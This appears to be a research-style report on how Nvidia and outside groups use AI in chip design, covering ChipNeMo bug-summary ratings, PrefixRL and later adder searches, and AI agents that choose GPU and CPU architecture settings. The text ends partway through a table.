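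The exception was modifying existing code, where the specialised model passed 65.1% and GPT-5 passed 43.6%. The team had trained its model for this task by removing features from working designs and having the model restore them. So in early 2026, specialised training could still help when it closely matched the job. But both general models date from 2025, and their successors may have overtaken the specialised model on the other three tasks.

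Combining the two kinds of model worked much better than using either alone. In the full ACE-RTL system, the specialised model writes the code, a simulator tests it, and Claude 4 Sonnet reads the errors and suggests a repair. The system makes five attempts in parallel, each with up to 30 rounds of this process. It solved between 81% and 96% of the problems, depending on the task. This is a strong result, but the system could run the benchmark's own tests after every attempt, and an engineer with a new design doesn't have a finished set of tests. The system still did well when Claude also wrote the code, but it did better with the specialised model.

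ACE-RTL was trained on public code, so it doesn't replace ChipNeMo as a source of knowledge about Nvidia's own chips, but it does show the direction the research took. In a 2025 talk, *AI Chip Design*, Mark Ren, who led the work on ChipNeMo, listed model merging and agents that write and debug RTL among recent projects. Ren has since left Nvidia to run Agentrys, a chip-design start-up that has raised $24.5 million, according to Axios (2026).

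Nvidia has also paired the ACE-RTL agent with Nemotron 3 Ultra, its own general model, and reports that the combination has the best accuracy among open models on RTL coding. Companies can train Nemotron further on their private data and run it on their own machines, according to IT-Online, so Nvidia could build a new ChipNeMo on it. Nvidia's debugging system for multi-GPU simulations already runs on general models.

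It is unclear from Dally's 2026 remarks whether a general model has replaced ChipNeMo. Tom's Hardware quoted him as saying "We had a series of LLMs", and the past tense suggests they are no longer in use. But he then said in the present tense that junior designers can ask ChipNeMo their questions. The name may now refer to a model quite different from the one that engineers rated in 2023.

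## Engineers' ratings of AI bug summaries and assignments

When a test fails at Nvidia, a report goes into the company's internal bug system, and it can include many pages of test data. A designer then receives an "ARB", short for "action required by", and is under time pressure to fix the bug. Dally described this process to IEEE Spectrum in 2023.

In the invented example of the faulty queue, the first ARB might go to the designer of the colour unit. Each designer who passes the report on adds comments, signal recordings or another log. By the time the queue's designer gets an ARB, the report has a dozen comments, and the useful fact in it is that one request disappeared. The queue's designer corrects the late "full" signal, reruns the test and closes the report.

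Nvidia's researchers thought a language model could write a technical summary of a bug for the engineer, write another summary for managers, and suggest who should act next. According to Liu and colleagues, engineering managers spend a lot of time reading the bug database to find out how a project stands. The database also holds feature requests and ordinary tasks, so not every "bug" is a fault.

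The sample that Liu and colleagues printed is in fact a request to measure how much power certain blocks of a finished chip use. Its technical summary is good and includes the test conditions and the number of modules. The managers' summary is poor because it retells three short comments one by one and, at 78 words, is longer than the comments themselves, which total 59. A manager would rather read that the work is stuck because User B hasn't said what is needed or by when.

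The model chose "User B" for the assignment. This was sensible but required no knowledge of chips, since the last comment asks User B for details. Picking the queue's designer from a report about wrong colours is much harder. That requires finding the source of a problem from logs and reports, which Liu and colleagues put in a separate category called triage and left for later research.

### Summarising a report in parts

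ChipNeMo could take in only about 4,000 tokens at once, and many reports were longer. The team first replaced long file paths with short aliases. This saved space and let the model recognise the same file in different places.

They then used hierarchical summarisation, which means summarising the parts and then summarising the summaries. Suppose the queue's report has 60,000 tokens. Software cuts it into 20 parts of 3,000 tokens, and the model writes a 400-token summary of each. The 20 summaries total 8,000 tokens, which is still too long, so the software cuts them into three parts and the model summarises those. The three new summaries total 1,200 tokens, and the model writes the final summary from them.

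The weakness of this method is that it can drop details that look unimportant separately but matter together. For example, part 4 of the report might include the fact that the test passes when memory responds quickly, and part 15 the fact that somebody edited the queue the day before. If the first round of summaries leaves out either fact, later rounds can't connect them.

Liu and colleagues checked for such losses with a version of GPT-4 that could read 32,000 tokens, enough for any report in their test. Reading whole reports made little difference to GPT-4's ratings, which fell slightly for technical summaries and assignments and rose slightly for managers' summaries. But 32,000 tokens is only about eight times what ChipNeMo could read, so the check doesn't cover reports as long as the invented one. A weaker model might also lose more in each round than GPT-4 did.

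### The 30-bug test

The team set aside 30 bugs that were hard for a person to summarise quickly, for example because they had long comment histories. People then rated each model's output from 1 to 7 on the three tasks. The models read the reports in parts in every row except the second.

| Model | Managers' summary | Technical summary | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.25 | 6.30 | 6.00 |
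| GPT-4, whole report at once | 6.45 | 6.14 | 5.78 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 4.95 | 4.35 | 5.00 |
| LLaMA2-70B, Nvidia's general chat tuning | 5.35 | 4.95 | 4.73 |
| ChipNeMo-70B, general chat tuning | 5.35 | 5.00 | 5.45 |
| ChipNeMo-70B, chip examples added | 5.25 | 5.05 | 4.27 |
| ChipNeMo-70B, chip examples, no quality scores | 5.15 | 4.50 | 5.45 |

GPT-4 scored higher than every version of ChipNeMo on all three tasks. The version that Nvidia chose for its main comparison, in the second-to-last row, scored 1 to 1.7 points lower than GPT-4. Liu and colleagues wrote that this version improved on LLaMA2-70B-Chat. In the detailed scores, it did better on both kinds of summary but worse on assignment, with 4.27 against 5.00. The paper's introduction reports ratings above 5 for summaries and assignments, but no single version in the table scored above 5 on all three tasks.

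The team had expected ChipNeMo to do well here, because bug records made up a tenth of its training text. They say the improvement was small because summarising needs little specialist knowledge. The fourth and fifth rows, which differ only in the training on Nvidia's data, support this. That training added 0.05 points to technical summaries and nothing to managers' summaries, but had added more than two points to the chatbot's ratings.

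Results from a separate set of 70 multiple-choice questions about bugs also fit the explanation. ChipNeMo-70B got 65.8% right, compared with 56.9% for LLaMA2-70B and 63.4% for GPT-4. So the training improved the model's answers about Nvidia's bugs, to about GPT-4's level. GPT-4 still wrote better summaries, presumably because it was better at reading and writing in general.

The ratings for assignment are harder to explain. Nvidia's training raised the rating by 0.72, perhaps because the model had learned who works on what. Adding the chip examples then lowered it by 1.18, even though 648 of the 1,430 examples were about bugs and some showed how to assign a task. ChipNeMo did not get worse when it learned from the same examples without quality scores, so the cause may be the scores, which Liu and colleagues already suspected of harming the chatbot.

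The drop in assignment scores from 5.45 to 4.27 may also be due to chance. Thirty whole-number ratings can't average 6.25 or 4.95, so the published averages don't come from one rating for each of the 30 bugs. For the six models that read the reports in parts, the summary scores are all multiples of 0.05, which fits 20 ratings, and the assignment scores all fit 11. If there were only 11 ratings, the drop amounts to 13 points in total, and three badly wrong assignments could account for it. GPT-4's lead on summaries is large and appears in both kinds of summary, so it is much safer to believe.

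A seven-point scale is also an odd way to judge an assignment, because a rating of 6 may mean that the model named the right developer or that its choice looked reasonable to someone who had just read the report. Research on bug assignment usually measures how often the right developer comes first, or among the first few, in a list of suggestions. Nvidia could have compared the model's choice with the person who eventually fixed each bug.

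### Why Dally expected early gains from bug reports

Dally expected in 2023 that bug reports would bring the earliest gains, and Nvidia's announcement supported this. Merritt wrote that, of the three tools, the one for keeping descriptions of known bugs up to date had been the best received so far.

This is consistent with the ratings, because Dally was talking about how useful the summaries would be, and the test shows how little Nvidia's special training improved them. A job that needs no special training is a natural place for early gains, since even an ordinary model can do it fairly well. The engineer also has the full report and can check any doubtful sentence. But the result weakens one of Dally's other arguments, that the makers of chip-design software could not match ChipNeMo without Nvidia's thirty years of documents, because a company could have gotten better bug summaries from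 GPT-4.

*Nvidia Trains LLM on Chip Design* (Ward-Foxton, 2023) quotes Dally as saying that even "a couple percent" more productivity would be worth it, though Nvidia's goals were higher. If a designer takes 20 minutes to read a long report and 10 hours to find and fix the fault, a summary that cuts the reading to 5 minutes saves about 2% of the work. A correct assignment saves far more if the report would otherwise have spent a day with the wrong designer. Assignment therefore probably offers the larger gain, but the evidence from 2023 is weakest there.

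### What is known about BugNeMo

The name BugNeMo comes from Dally's conversation at GTC in 2026. In the remark Tom's Hardware quoted, Dally didn't mention bug reports among the training material for BugNeMo and ChipNeMo, although ChipNeMo had been trained on them in 2023.

The other accounts don't make clear whether BugNeMo is a separate model or a newer name for the bug tool that Nvidia was already trying out in 2023. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* names BugNeMo alongside ChipNeMo, but then describes the uses in the 2023 paper, where ChipNeMo itself summarised the bugs. Computer Weekly credited ChipNeMo with both summarising and routing bug reports.

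Nvidia has not published figures for BugNeMo's accuracy, how many engineers use it or how many reports it handles. The 30-bug ratings are for ChipNeMo and are about three years old, so they don't show how accurate BugNeMo is.

Computer Weekly says that the model "automatically" routes reports to the right designers, while in 2023 it only recommended a name. A person can catch a bad recommendation before anybody loses time, but if the word is exact, the first person to notice a mistake is now the designer who receives somebody else's bug. The most useful figures would be the share of reports that go to the right designer first time, and the usual time from failure to fix before and after Nvidia introduced the tool.

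### Statistical models or language models

A language model may not be the best tool for assigning bugs. In November 2025 Sohil Grandhi, an Nvidia engineer, discussed the choice of AI tools in a keynote "challenge paper" at Verification Futures, a conference in Austin (Tessolve, 2025). His slides, *Overcoming the Challenges of Blending Hardware Verification Expertise with AI* (Grandhi, 2025), recommend older machine-learning methods for numbers and other structured data, and language models for free text. They list sorting bugs into classes as a task for the older methods.

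A statistical model can learn from thousands of closed bugs, each with a module, a test name, an error code and the team that fixed it. It takes little compute, can attach a probability to each team, and is easy to test on last year's bugs. Luu and colleagues' program, which identified the faulty module on its first attempt in 77% of cases, is a tool of this general kind. But a statistical model can't follow a conversation unless somebody turns the comments into data, and what it has learned goes out of date when teams reorganise. In the sample about power measurements, the deciding evidence was a question in the last comment, which a language model could read directly. The two methods can work together, with a classifier proposing three teams and a language model reading the comments to choose between them.

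Grandhi also recommends statistical models for choosing tests. Engineers rerun old tests after each change to check that nothing has broken, and a large project can have tens of thousands of these tests. A model trained on past changes and failures can predict which tests a new change is likely to break. After an edit to the queue, it might put the memory tests first and leave most of the display tests for the weekend. But a fault in the queue can appear as a wrong colour, so the team still has to run the full set from time to time.

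In another of the talk's examples, a change to a compiler, which translates code for a processor, passes every test but makes an important customer's benchmark 2% slower. An alarm with a fixed threshold of 5% would miss this, and one with a threshold of 1% might go off every night because of random variation. A statistical model first estimates how much each benchmark normally varies. If a benchmark normally varies by only 0.3%, a 2% slowdown stands out.

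The main example for language models is a failed simulation that leaves a 100-megabyte log, with messages from dozens of modules mixed together. Nenni (2026), in *Nvidia Overcoming the Challenges of Blending Hardware Verification Expertise with AI*, a write-up of the talk, explains that a model can pick out the relevant errors, summarise likely causes and suggest what to check next. This is harder than the write-up suggests. At about four characters per token, the log has about 25 million tokens, so even a model that reads a million at a time would need 25 passes. In practice, ordinary software has to find the first error and extract the lines around it, and a mistake at that step can leave the cause out of the text the model receives.

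The talk describes three common mistakes. One is "magic wand" thinking, in which a team expects instant results without preparing its data. Another is choosing the wrong tool, such as a language model where, according to Nenni, a simple statistical model would be more reliable. The third is poor data, which is a risk with bug records. If a manager closes most of the reports and the database lists whoever closed a report as its owner, a classifier trained on those records will learn to send most bugs to the manager.

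Grandhi drew on experience at Intel and Nvidia, but the examples in the talk involve open-source tools and include no results from either company. The talk is therefore good evidence of what one practising engineer recommends, but provides little evidence of what Nvidia's teams do. Its advice to start with one small problem and leave the final judgement to engineers suits bug reports well. A team could have a model suggest which designer should handle each new report, let a person decide, and count how often the two agree before allowing the model to send reports itself.

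## Search experiments on arithmetic circuits

PrefixRL searches for better adders and a few related circuits with the same structure. Nvidia's claims about it are easier to test than its claims about ChipNeMo, because software can measure a circuit's size and speed, while a person has to judge a bug summary. Several outside teams have compared their own methods with PrefixRL.

### The order of the carries

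Children learn to add in columns from the right, carrying a 1 when a column overflows. A circuit can add binary numbers the same way, but with 64-bit numbers the last column has to wait for the other 63.

The wait is avoidable because the two bits in a column already reveal a lot. If both are 1, the column *generates* a carry, whatever arrives from the right. If exactly one is 1, the column *propagates*, which means that it sends out a carry only if it receives one. If both are 0, no carry leaves. For bits a and b in column i:

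g_i = a_i AND b_i

p_i = a_i XOR b_i

The same two signals can describe a group of neighbouring columns. To join a higher group H to the lower group L beside it, the circuit computes:

G = G_H OR (P_H AND G_L)

P = P_H AND P_L

The joined group generates a carry if H generates one, or if L generates one and H propagates it. For example, 7 + 1 is 0111 + 0001 in binary. Column 0 generates a carry, columns 1 and 2 propagate it, and it stops in column 3, where both bits are 0. The result is 1000, or 8.

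Each column needs to know whether a carry arrives, so the circuit must work out the joined signals for every group that ends at column 0. It can build those groups in any way that keeps the columns in order, because the rule is associative: joining A and B and then C gives the same result as joining A to B and C together. Engineers call each joining step a node. If node (3,2) joins columns 3 and 2, a 4-bit adder could have either of these structures:

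| Structure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial chain | (1,0) | (2,0) | (3,0) | 3 |
| Sklansky tree | (1,0) and (3,2) | (2,0) and (3,0) | none | 4 |

The tree, named after the engineer Jack Sklansky, joins columns 3 and 2 at the same time as columns 1 and 0. It finishes one level sooner but needs an extra node. The mathematician Marc Snir proved in 1986 that the number of nodes plus the number of levels in an n-bit adder is at least 2n − 2. Both structures here have the minimum total of 6, so removing a level required adding a node.

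At this size, there are only ten combinations, because column 1 can build its group in one way, column 2 in two ways and column 3 in five. Each further column multiplies the total by a larger number. *PrefixAgent* (Zuo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for 16 bits at about 10^48, and many adders in a GPU are wider than 16 bits.

### Only just fast enough

An adder's result only has to be ready by the end of its clock cycle. At 2 GHz, a cycle lasts 0.5 nanoseconds, so if other logic in the same cycle needs 0.09 ns, the adder has 0.41 ns. An adder that finishes in 0.30 ns doesn't make the chip faster, because the cycle still lasts 0.5 ns, and it probably wastes area and power. This is why Dally wants an adder that "barely meets timing", as PC Gamer quoted him.

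Jayasuriya, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Discovery*, measured several 32-bit adders under the same conditions. The first four rows below are textbook designs, and the last three come from the team's AI search, which is separate from Nvidia's.

| 32-bit adder | Nodes | Levels | Delay (ns) | Area (µm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial chain | 31 | 31 | 1.219 | 175 |
| Brent-Kung | 57 | 8 | 0.464 | 264 |
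| Sklansky | 80 | 5 | 0.406 | 322 |
| Kogge-Stone | 129 | 5 | 0.362 | 457 |
| AI, compact | 58 | 7 | 0.406 | 262 |
| AI, balanced | 63 | 7 | 0.364 | 280 |
| AI, fast | 96 | 5 | 0.302 | 373 |

With a delay limit of 0.41 ns, the best textbook design is Sklansky's, at 322 µm². The compact AI design has the same delay and is 19% smaller.

Engineers compare such designs by their *Pareto front*. A design is on the front unless another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Among themselves, the four textbook adders are all on the front, because each is faster but larger than the one above it. When the three AI designs are added, the serial chain is the only textbook adder left on the front, because it is still the smallest.

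Counting levels is a poor way to predict speed. The balanced AI design has two more levels than Sklansky's but is faster. A gate takes longer to switch when it drives many others, and a single node in Sklansky's design drives as many as 16, compared with at most seven in the balanced design. Counting nodes and levels would not account for this delay, so PrefixRL measures finished circuits instead.

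### How PrefixRL searches

The method comes from *PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022), which represents an adder as a triangular grid with one square for each possible node. The squares for the inputs and final outputs are always filled, and the rest are optional. A 4-bit adder has three optional squares, a 16-bit adder has 105, and a 64-bit adder has 1,953.

Each move adds or removes one node. Adding node (3,2) to the 4-bit serial chain produces the Sklansky tree, and a diagram in Dally's 2023 slides shows the same move. Other moves leave the circuit without a node it needs. For example, if the program adds (3,1) to the chain, that node needs the joined signals of columns 2 and 1, which nothing in the chain computes. The software then adds the missing node, (2,1), so every circuit the program tries can add numbers correctly.

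According to NVIDIA's blog post *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which TechPowerUp covered in July 2022, software next translates the nodes into logic gates. A physical synthesis tool then improves the circuit by resizing gates, duplicating some and inserting buffers, which strengthen signals. The tool measures the circuit's area and delay, and the program's reward is the improvement in each since the last move.

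The program uses Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the total future reward from each possible move. It can therefore make a move that enlarges the circuit if the estimated reward from later moves more than makes up for it. Researchers had earlier used this kind of learning to play Atari video games, and Dally compared the two at GTC.

The network makes separate estimates for area and delay, and a fixed weight combines them. Song, Swope and colleagues (2024), in *CircuitVAE*, a follow-up from Nvidia, give a formula of this kind:

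cost = ω × (10 × delay in ns) + (1 − ω) × (area in µm² / 100)

When ω is 0.33, area matters more, and the Sklansky adder in the table above scores 3.50 against 4.26 for the larger Kogge-Stone adder, where lower is better. When ω is 0.95, Kogge-Stone scores better, with 3.67 against 4.02. Nvidia trained a separate PrefixRL agent for each of several values of ω, and the best circuits from all the agents make up PrefixRL's Pareto front. An engineer can pick the smallest circuit on the front that meets the timing requirement.

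Dally said low power was also a goal, and *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* lists power as part of the reward. In Nvidia's own account, however, the reward covers only area and delay. The team found that power closely followed area in these circuits, so a search for small adders should usually find low-power ones too.

Synthesis is the slow part, taking about 35 seconds for one 64-bit adder, so Nvidia ran it on 256 CPUs for each GPU, stored the results in case the same circuit came up again, and let the program keep making moves while it waited for rewards. Even so, training for the 64-bit case took more than 32,000 GPU hours. That is over one and a half times what Nvidia used to train ChipNeMo-70B on the company's own text, though the GPUs may not have been the same model. A chip company can justify this much computation only for a circuit it will use many times.

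### What Nvidia found

Nvidia's published figures for PrefixRL use different baselines. Roy and colleagues reported adders with up to 16.0% less area at 32 bits and up to 30.2% less at 64 bits than earlier published designs at the same delay. The blog post reported that PrefixRL's best 64-bit adder had 25% less area than one from a leading commercial design tool at the same delay.

Dally's slides instead compare delay at a fixed area of 51 µm². The commercial tool's 64-bit adder took 550 picoseconds and PrefixRL's took 320, or 42% less. One of the adders in the blog post is smaller and faster than either, at 31.4 µm² and 186 picoseconds. The two sets of circuits were therefore probably designed for different manufacturing processes, and only comparisons within each set are fair.

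Dally didn't say by what measure the designs were "20 or 30%" better than human ones. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* gives the 25% result as an example. That result is within his range, but it comes from a comparison with a commercial tool's adder, not one that a person designed. The comparison with published designs is closer to what he described, and its 30.2% result is near the top of his range. Both percentages are the largest gaps Nvidia found, so an engineer who needs an adder at another speed may save less.

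Nvidia also used PrefixRL's circuits in products. According to the blog post, its Hopper GPU architecture has nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. Each instance is one copy on the chip, so they could all come from a few designs. Still, this is much better evidence of a change in practice than the ChipNeMo ratings, because Nvidia manufactured and sold chips containing these circuits. Dally spoke of PrefixRL in the present tense in 2026, which suggests that Nvidia still uses it, but the GTC coverage doesn't include a count for any later GPU.

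### Later searches

Nvidia's own follow-up, CircuitVAE, needed far fewer measurements. It trains a neural network to turn each adder into a list of numbers, so that circuits with similar costs get similar lists. A second network predicts the cost from the list. The program adjusts the numbers to lower the predicted cost, turns them back into an adder, measures that adder by synthesis and retrains both networks with the new measurement.

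The predictions are reliable only near circuits the program has already measured. Without a constraint, the search drifts to lists with a low predicted cost but a high real cost. Song and colleagues largely fixed this by adding a penalty for moving too far from familiar circuits.

They compared four methods on 64-bit adders, with fewer than 70,000 simulations each. At a weight of 0.66, the typical best results of three of them were:

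| Method | Area (µm²) | Delay (ns) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitVAE | 572 | 0.360 | 4.31 |
| Genetic algorithm | 598 | 0.363 | 4.44 |
| PrefixRL | 650 | 0.368 | 4.63 |

CircuitVAE matched PrefixRL's best adder with 2.7 times fewer simulations. A genetic algorithm also outperformed PrefixRL at all three weights tested. This decades-old method repeatedly alters and recombines the best designs so far. PrefixRL was given little computation in this comparison, whereas Zuo and colleagues cite more than 500,000 training steps for a 64-bit adder in the original PrefixRL work. Still, the result suggests that most of the gain comes from measuring real circuits during the search, and that reinforcement learning is only one way to use those measurements.

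The team also tested CircuitVAE more realistically, on a 31-bit adder from a real Nvidia design, where the bits of a number reach the adder at different times. They recorded those arrival times and searched for designs to suit them, then built the most promising ones with a commercial tool and a proprietary library of 8-nanometre cells. The new adders beat both the tool's own designs and the standard human ones on area and delay together.

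*Scalable and Effective Arithmetic Tree Generation for Adder and Multiplier Designs* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from outside Nvidia, treats adder and multiplier design as a single-player game of building trees. For 128-bit adders, it reports up to 26% less delay and 30% smaller size than PrefixRL. These are theoretical measures, and the table of 32-bit adders shows that such measures can be far from the speed of a finished circuit.

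Ding, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGPT*, found that PrefixRL's results depended on its starting circuit, which matters because Nvidia describes it as learning from scratch. When designing 32-bit adders with at most eight levels, PrefixRL got down to 56 nodes from a Brent-Kung start, but never below 128 from a Kogge-Stone start, and it found no valid design from a random start. Their own program, which builds each adder node by node and rules out illegal choices as it goes, reached 55 nodes every time. Each run could try only 100,000 designs, so PrefixRL might have done better with more time, but a good human design seems to have been a valuable starting point.

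Researchers have also used language models to search for adder designs. Zuo and colleagues tried to reproduce an earlier system that asks a model to write out a whole adder. Beyond 16 bits, it produced only serial chains and copies of the circuits they had supplied. In their own system, PrefixAgent, the model instead chooses which nodes to regroup, ordinary software makes the change, and a timing tool reports the effect. On one 64-bit task, PrefixAgent found an adder 13% smaller than the best one from the team's reimplementation of PrefixRL. The model didn't need retraining for each new task.

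But PrefixAgent's adders were only 3 to 6% smaller than a commercial tool's at almost the same delay, far below Nvidia's 25%, even though PrefixAgent had done better than PrefixRL in the other test. Zuo and colleagues used different tools, manufacturing processes and timing requirements from Nvidia's, and they tested one timing target at a time instead of looking for the largest gap along a curve. Their result still suggests that Nvidia's 25% was a favourable case.

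### Checking a design that nobody understands

A strange-looking adder need not worry a verification engineer the way other strange-looking circuits normally would, because a computer can check the whole adder against its one-line specification, s = a + b.

Jayasuriya and colleagues checked that their 32-bit adders were equivalent to a reference adder. Two 32-bit inputs have 2^64 possible combinations, too many to test one by one. The team gave the new circuit and the reference adder the same unknown inputs and used a solver, a program for logic problems, to check whether any inputs could make their outputs differ. The solver proved that none could. The team repeated the proof after software had mapped the circuit onto real gates, in case that step had introduced a mistake. Zuo and colleagues also checked all of their adders for equivalence.

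PrefixRL's repair step also stops the program from saving area by leaving out some carries, so the program can improve its score only by making a correct adder smaller or faster.

An adder's speed is less certain than its function because the search relies on a tool's estimates of area and delay. Song and colleagues ran their search with an open-source synthesis tool and found that the commercial tool made different choices about gate sizes and placement. An adder that looks good in the search can therefore turn out slower in the final chip. The usual timing checks before tape-out should catch this, and the team can fall back on a standard adder.

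The proof works because the circuit is small and its purpose is simple. A Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors, according to NVIDIA, and no one-line formula can describe what they should all do. Design choices such as how many adders or how much memory to include are even harder to check.

### From an adder to a chip

A 25% smaller adder shrinks a chip by much less than 25%, because the adder is a small part even of the chip's arithmetic circuits. *AC-Refiner* (2025) explains that a multiplier has three parts. The first produces rows of partial products (as in long multiplication), the second compresses them to two rows, and only the third is an adder. A simple 16-bit multiplier starts with 256 partial products, so much of its area is in the first two parts.

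The parts also affect one another. *A Compression Tree Generation Method for High Performance VLSI Datapaths* (2026) says that a compression stage that works well in a multiplier on its own may not suit the complete circuit around it. Likewise, the best structure for an adder depends on when each bit arrives. Nvidia can allow for this in PrefixRL by including the surrounding logic in each synthesis run.

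Zuo and colleagues measured how much of the gain remained in a larger circuit. They built an array of 256 small units that multiply and add, as in an AI accelerator, and replaced both adders in each unit. This reduced the array's area by 0.9% to 2.9%, depending on the number format and tools. It reduced the delay by up to 10% with open-source tools but by less than 1% with commercial ones.

A rough estimate for Hopper gives an even smaller figure. If all 13,000 AI-designed circuits were 64-bit adders of 31.4 µm², 25% smaller than the alternative, each would save about 10.5 µm², and together they would save 0.14 mm². The H100, the main Hopper chip, measures about 814 mm², so the saving is less than 0.02% of its area. The real circuits vary in size, but even ten times the saving would be only 0.2% of the chip's area.

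How much energy better arithmetic circuits save depends on the kind of instruction. According to Dally's slides, a single half-precision multiply-and-add uses 1.5 picojoules, while fetching the instruction and its data uses another 30. If better circuits cut the energy of the arithmetic by a quarter, the whole instruction would use only about 1% less. But the matrix instructions that do most of the computation in AI perform many calculations at once, and the slides list their overhead as 22% or less of the energy of the arithmetic. The same cut would then save about a fifth of the total. PrefixRL alone would save less, because adders are only part of the arithmetic, but its circuits could help most in matrix instructions.

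## Tests of AI agents on architecture choices

Unlike the function of an adder, the right core count and cache size for a GPU depend on the software that customers will run. An AI agent can still search for good values by trial and error, and several research groups tested this approach in 2026.

### The search loop

The agent proposes a configuration and runs it in a simulator on sample workloads. It then reads which part of the chip slowed down the rest (the bottleneck), changes the configuration and tries again.

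An invented example chip has an area limit of 400 mm². Each core takes 4 mm², each megabyte of cache 2 mm² and each memory channel 20 mm². The chip computes and fetches data at the same time, so its run time is the longer of the compute time and the fetch time. With a smaller cache, it has to fetch more data.

| Trial | Cores | Cache (MB) | Memory channels | Computing (ms) | Fetching data (ms) | Run time (ms) |
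|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 4 | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 55 | 40 | 5 | 109 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 50 | 40 | 6 | 120 | 100 | 120 |
| 4 | 55 | 30 | 6 | 109 | 110 | 110 |

The first design spends a third of its time waiting for memory, so the agent replaces five cores with a fifth memory channel. Repeating the swap gains nothing, because the cores are now the bottleneck. In the fourth trial, the agent makes room for the sixth channel by shrinking the cache instead. The chip must then fetch 10% more data, but six channels have enough bandwidth for it.

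With ten possible values for each parameter, there are 1,000 combinations before applying the area limit. If a simulation takes a minute, one computer can try them all in 17 hours, so an agent is unnecessary. If it takes six hours, the same search takes about eight months. Six hours is realistic, since *LUMINA* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites 6,000 processor hours for simulating 1,000 GPU designs on one workload. When simulations are this slow, a good search method is one that needs few of them.

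### What Nvidia has published

Very little of Nvidia's internal practice is documented. The company's own publications describe some tools and one proposal.

The oldest of these, *MAGNet*, dates from 2019, years before language-model agents. It is a system from Nvidia's researchers for designing small AI accelerators. It has an adjustable hardware template, a program that fits a neural network onto the resulting hardware, and a tuner that searches for good combinations. The tuner uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the designs tried so far and uses it to pick the next one.

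*Need for Speed* (2021) describes NVArchSim, a simulator that Nvidia uses to evaluate new GPU features. Its developers argue that overly slow or overly precise models make architects less productive. They added detail to a component only when it made the whole system's results more accurate. NVArchSim runs orders of magnitude faster than most public GPU simulators, and Nvidia has used it on hundreds of workloads.

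In *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), Karthikeyan Sankaralingam of Nvidia Research writes that a well-resourced company tries thousands of parameter settings for each generation of chips, but only 50 to 100 designs that differ in structure, for example by having a new kind of unit. He proposes an "idea factory" in which agents invent mechanisms, other agents criticise them, simulators test them, and data from chips in use suggests the next problems.

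In one test, Sankaralingam gave agents problems from published papers with the solutions removed. They produced a workable mechanism in 95% of 165 runs, and in 32% it was the published one. Some of those papers may have been in the language model's training data, so the matches are weak evidence that the agents devised the solutions themselves. The factory is a proposal, so it doesn't show how Nvidia's product teams work.

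Nvidia has not published an account of AI agents choosing the configuration of a GPU it sells. Most of the evidence on whether the method works comes from other organisations.

### Beating an A100 in 20 trials

LUMINA, from Microsoft Research China, starts with the A100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia released in 2020. It can change eight parameters, including the number of cores, the size of the matrix units and the number of links to other GPUs. These give 4.7 million combinations. The workload is GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. To count as better than the A100, a design must produce the first token of an answer sooner, produce later tokens faster and take up less area.

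LUMINA first uses a language model to read the simulator's source code and work out which parameters affect which results. It then measures the effect of small changes. After each trial, it enlarges whatever caused the longest delay and takes the space from the least critical part. It also records failed attempts to avoid repeating them.

Zhang and colleagues first used a very simple simulator, similar to the invented example. In 1,000 trials, LUMINA found 421 designs better than the A100. Ant colony optimisation, a standard search method that uses no knowledge of chips, found 24. They then used LLMCompass, a more detailed simulator that took about a week to run 20 trials. LUMINA found six better designs, and none of the standard methods found any. The standard methods' failure is weak evidence on its own, because a method that succeeds in 24 of 1,000 trials would find nothing in 20 trials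 about 60% of the time. LUMINA's six successes are much less likely to be due to luck.

The table compares its two best designs with the A100. The last three rows are relative to the A100, and lower is better.

| | Design A | Design B | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 64 | 96 | 108 |
| Matrix unit size | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 | 16 × 16 |
| Links to other GPUs | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| Memory channels | 6 | 6 | 5 |
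| Area | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Time to first token | 0.72 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Time per later token | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |

The time to first token improves greatly, but later tokens are only 5% faster, and LLMCompass's estimates can differ from real hardware by up to 10%. Some of that error probably affects all three chips equally and cancels out, but a 5% lead could still disappear in a real chip. Part of the answer may also have come from the language model's training data, since Nvidia's later data-centre GPUs also have more links and faster matrix units.

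The researchers also helped LUMINA by building in rules to correct models' typical mistakes. They first tested three open models on multiple-choice questions about tuning a GPU, and the best, Qwen3-Next-80B, got 40% right. The rules they then wrote raised its score to 63%.

*MicroEvo* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for CPU cores. The team is from Southeast University in China and several other institutions, and one co-author works at Nvidia. They compared methods by hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of trade-offs a method's Pareto front covers. After 20 simulations, the MicroEvo agent scored 0.79 and a genetic algorithm 0.58. After 45, the agent's lead had narrowed, with scores of 0.82 and 0.66.

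An earlier method also used a language model but hardly learned from its trials, scoring 0.675 after 20 simulations and 0.679 after 45. With the same model, MicroEvo's score rose from 0.78 to 0.82. After a useful change, MicroEvo has the model write a general lesson, such as which cache setting saves power with little loss of speed, and adds the most useful lessons to later prompts. So the model's existing knowledge of chips gives the search a good start, but the search has to learn from its results to keep improving.

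On XiangShan, an open-source processor, MicroEvo's best design was 8.6% more energy-efficient than a design experts had tuned by hand. An expert-tuned design is a more demanding baseline than an old GPU, but this result also comes from a simulator.

### Knowledge of chips or skill at searching

In *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?*, Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo (2026) of Microsoft Research tried to find out whether an agent that improves a chip understands it or is just good at adjusting numbers until the score goes up. They gave the language model Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem in two forms, with the same possible designs and the same simulator. In one, the model saw 15 named parameters, such as the number of cores and the cache sizes. In the other, it saw 15 unnamed numbers between 0 and 1, and the simulator's measurements were also unnamed.

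The task was to speed up nine matrix multiplications on a chip no larger than an A100 made with a newer process. In some runs, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and suggested changes.

| Version | Average time (µs) | Best run (µs) | Trials per run |
|---|---|---|---|
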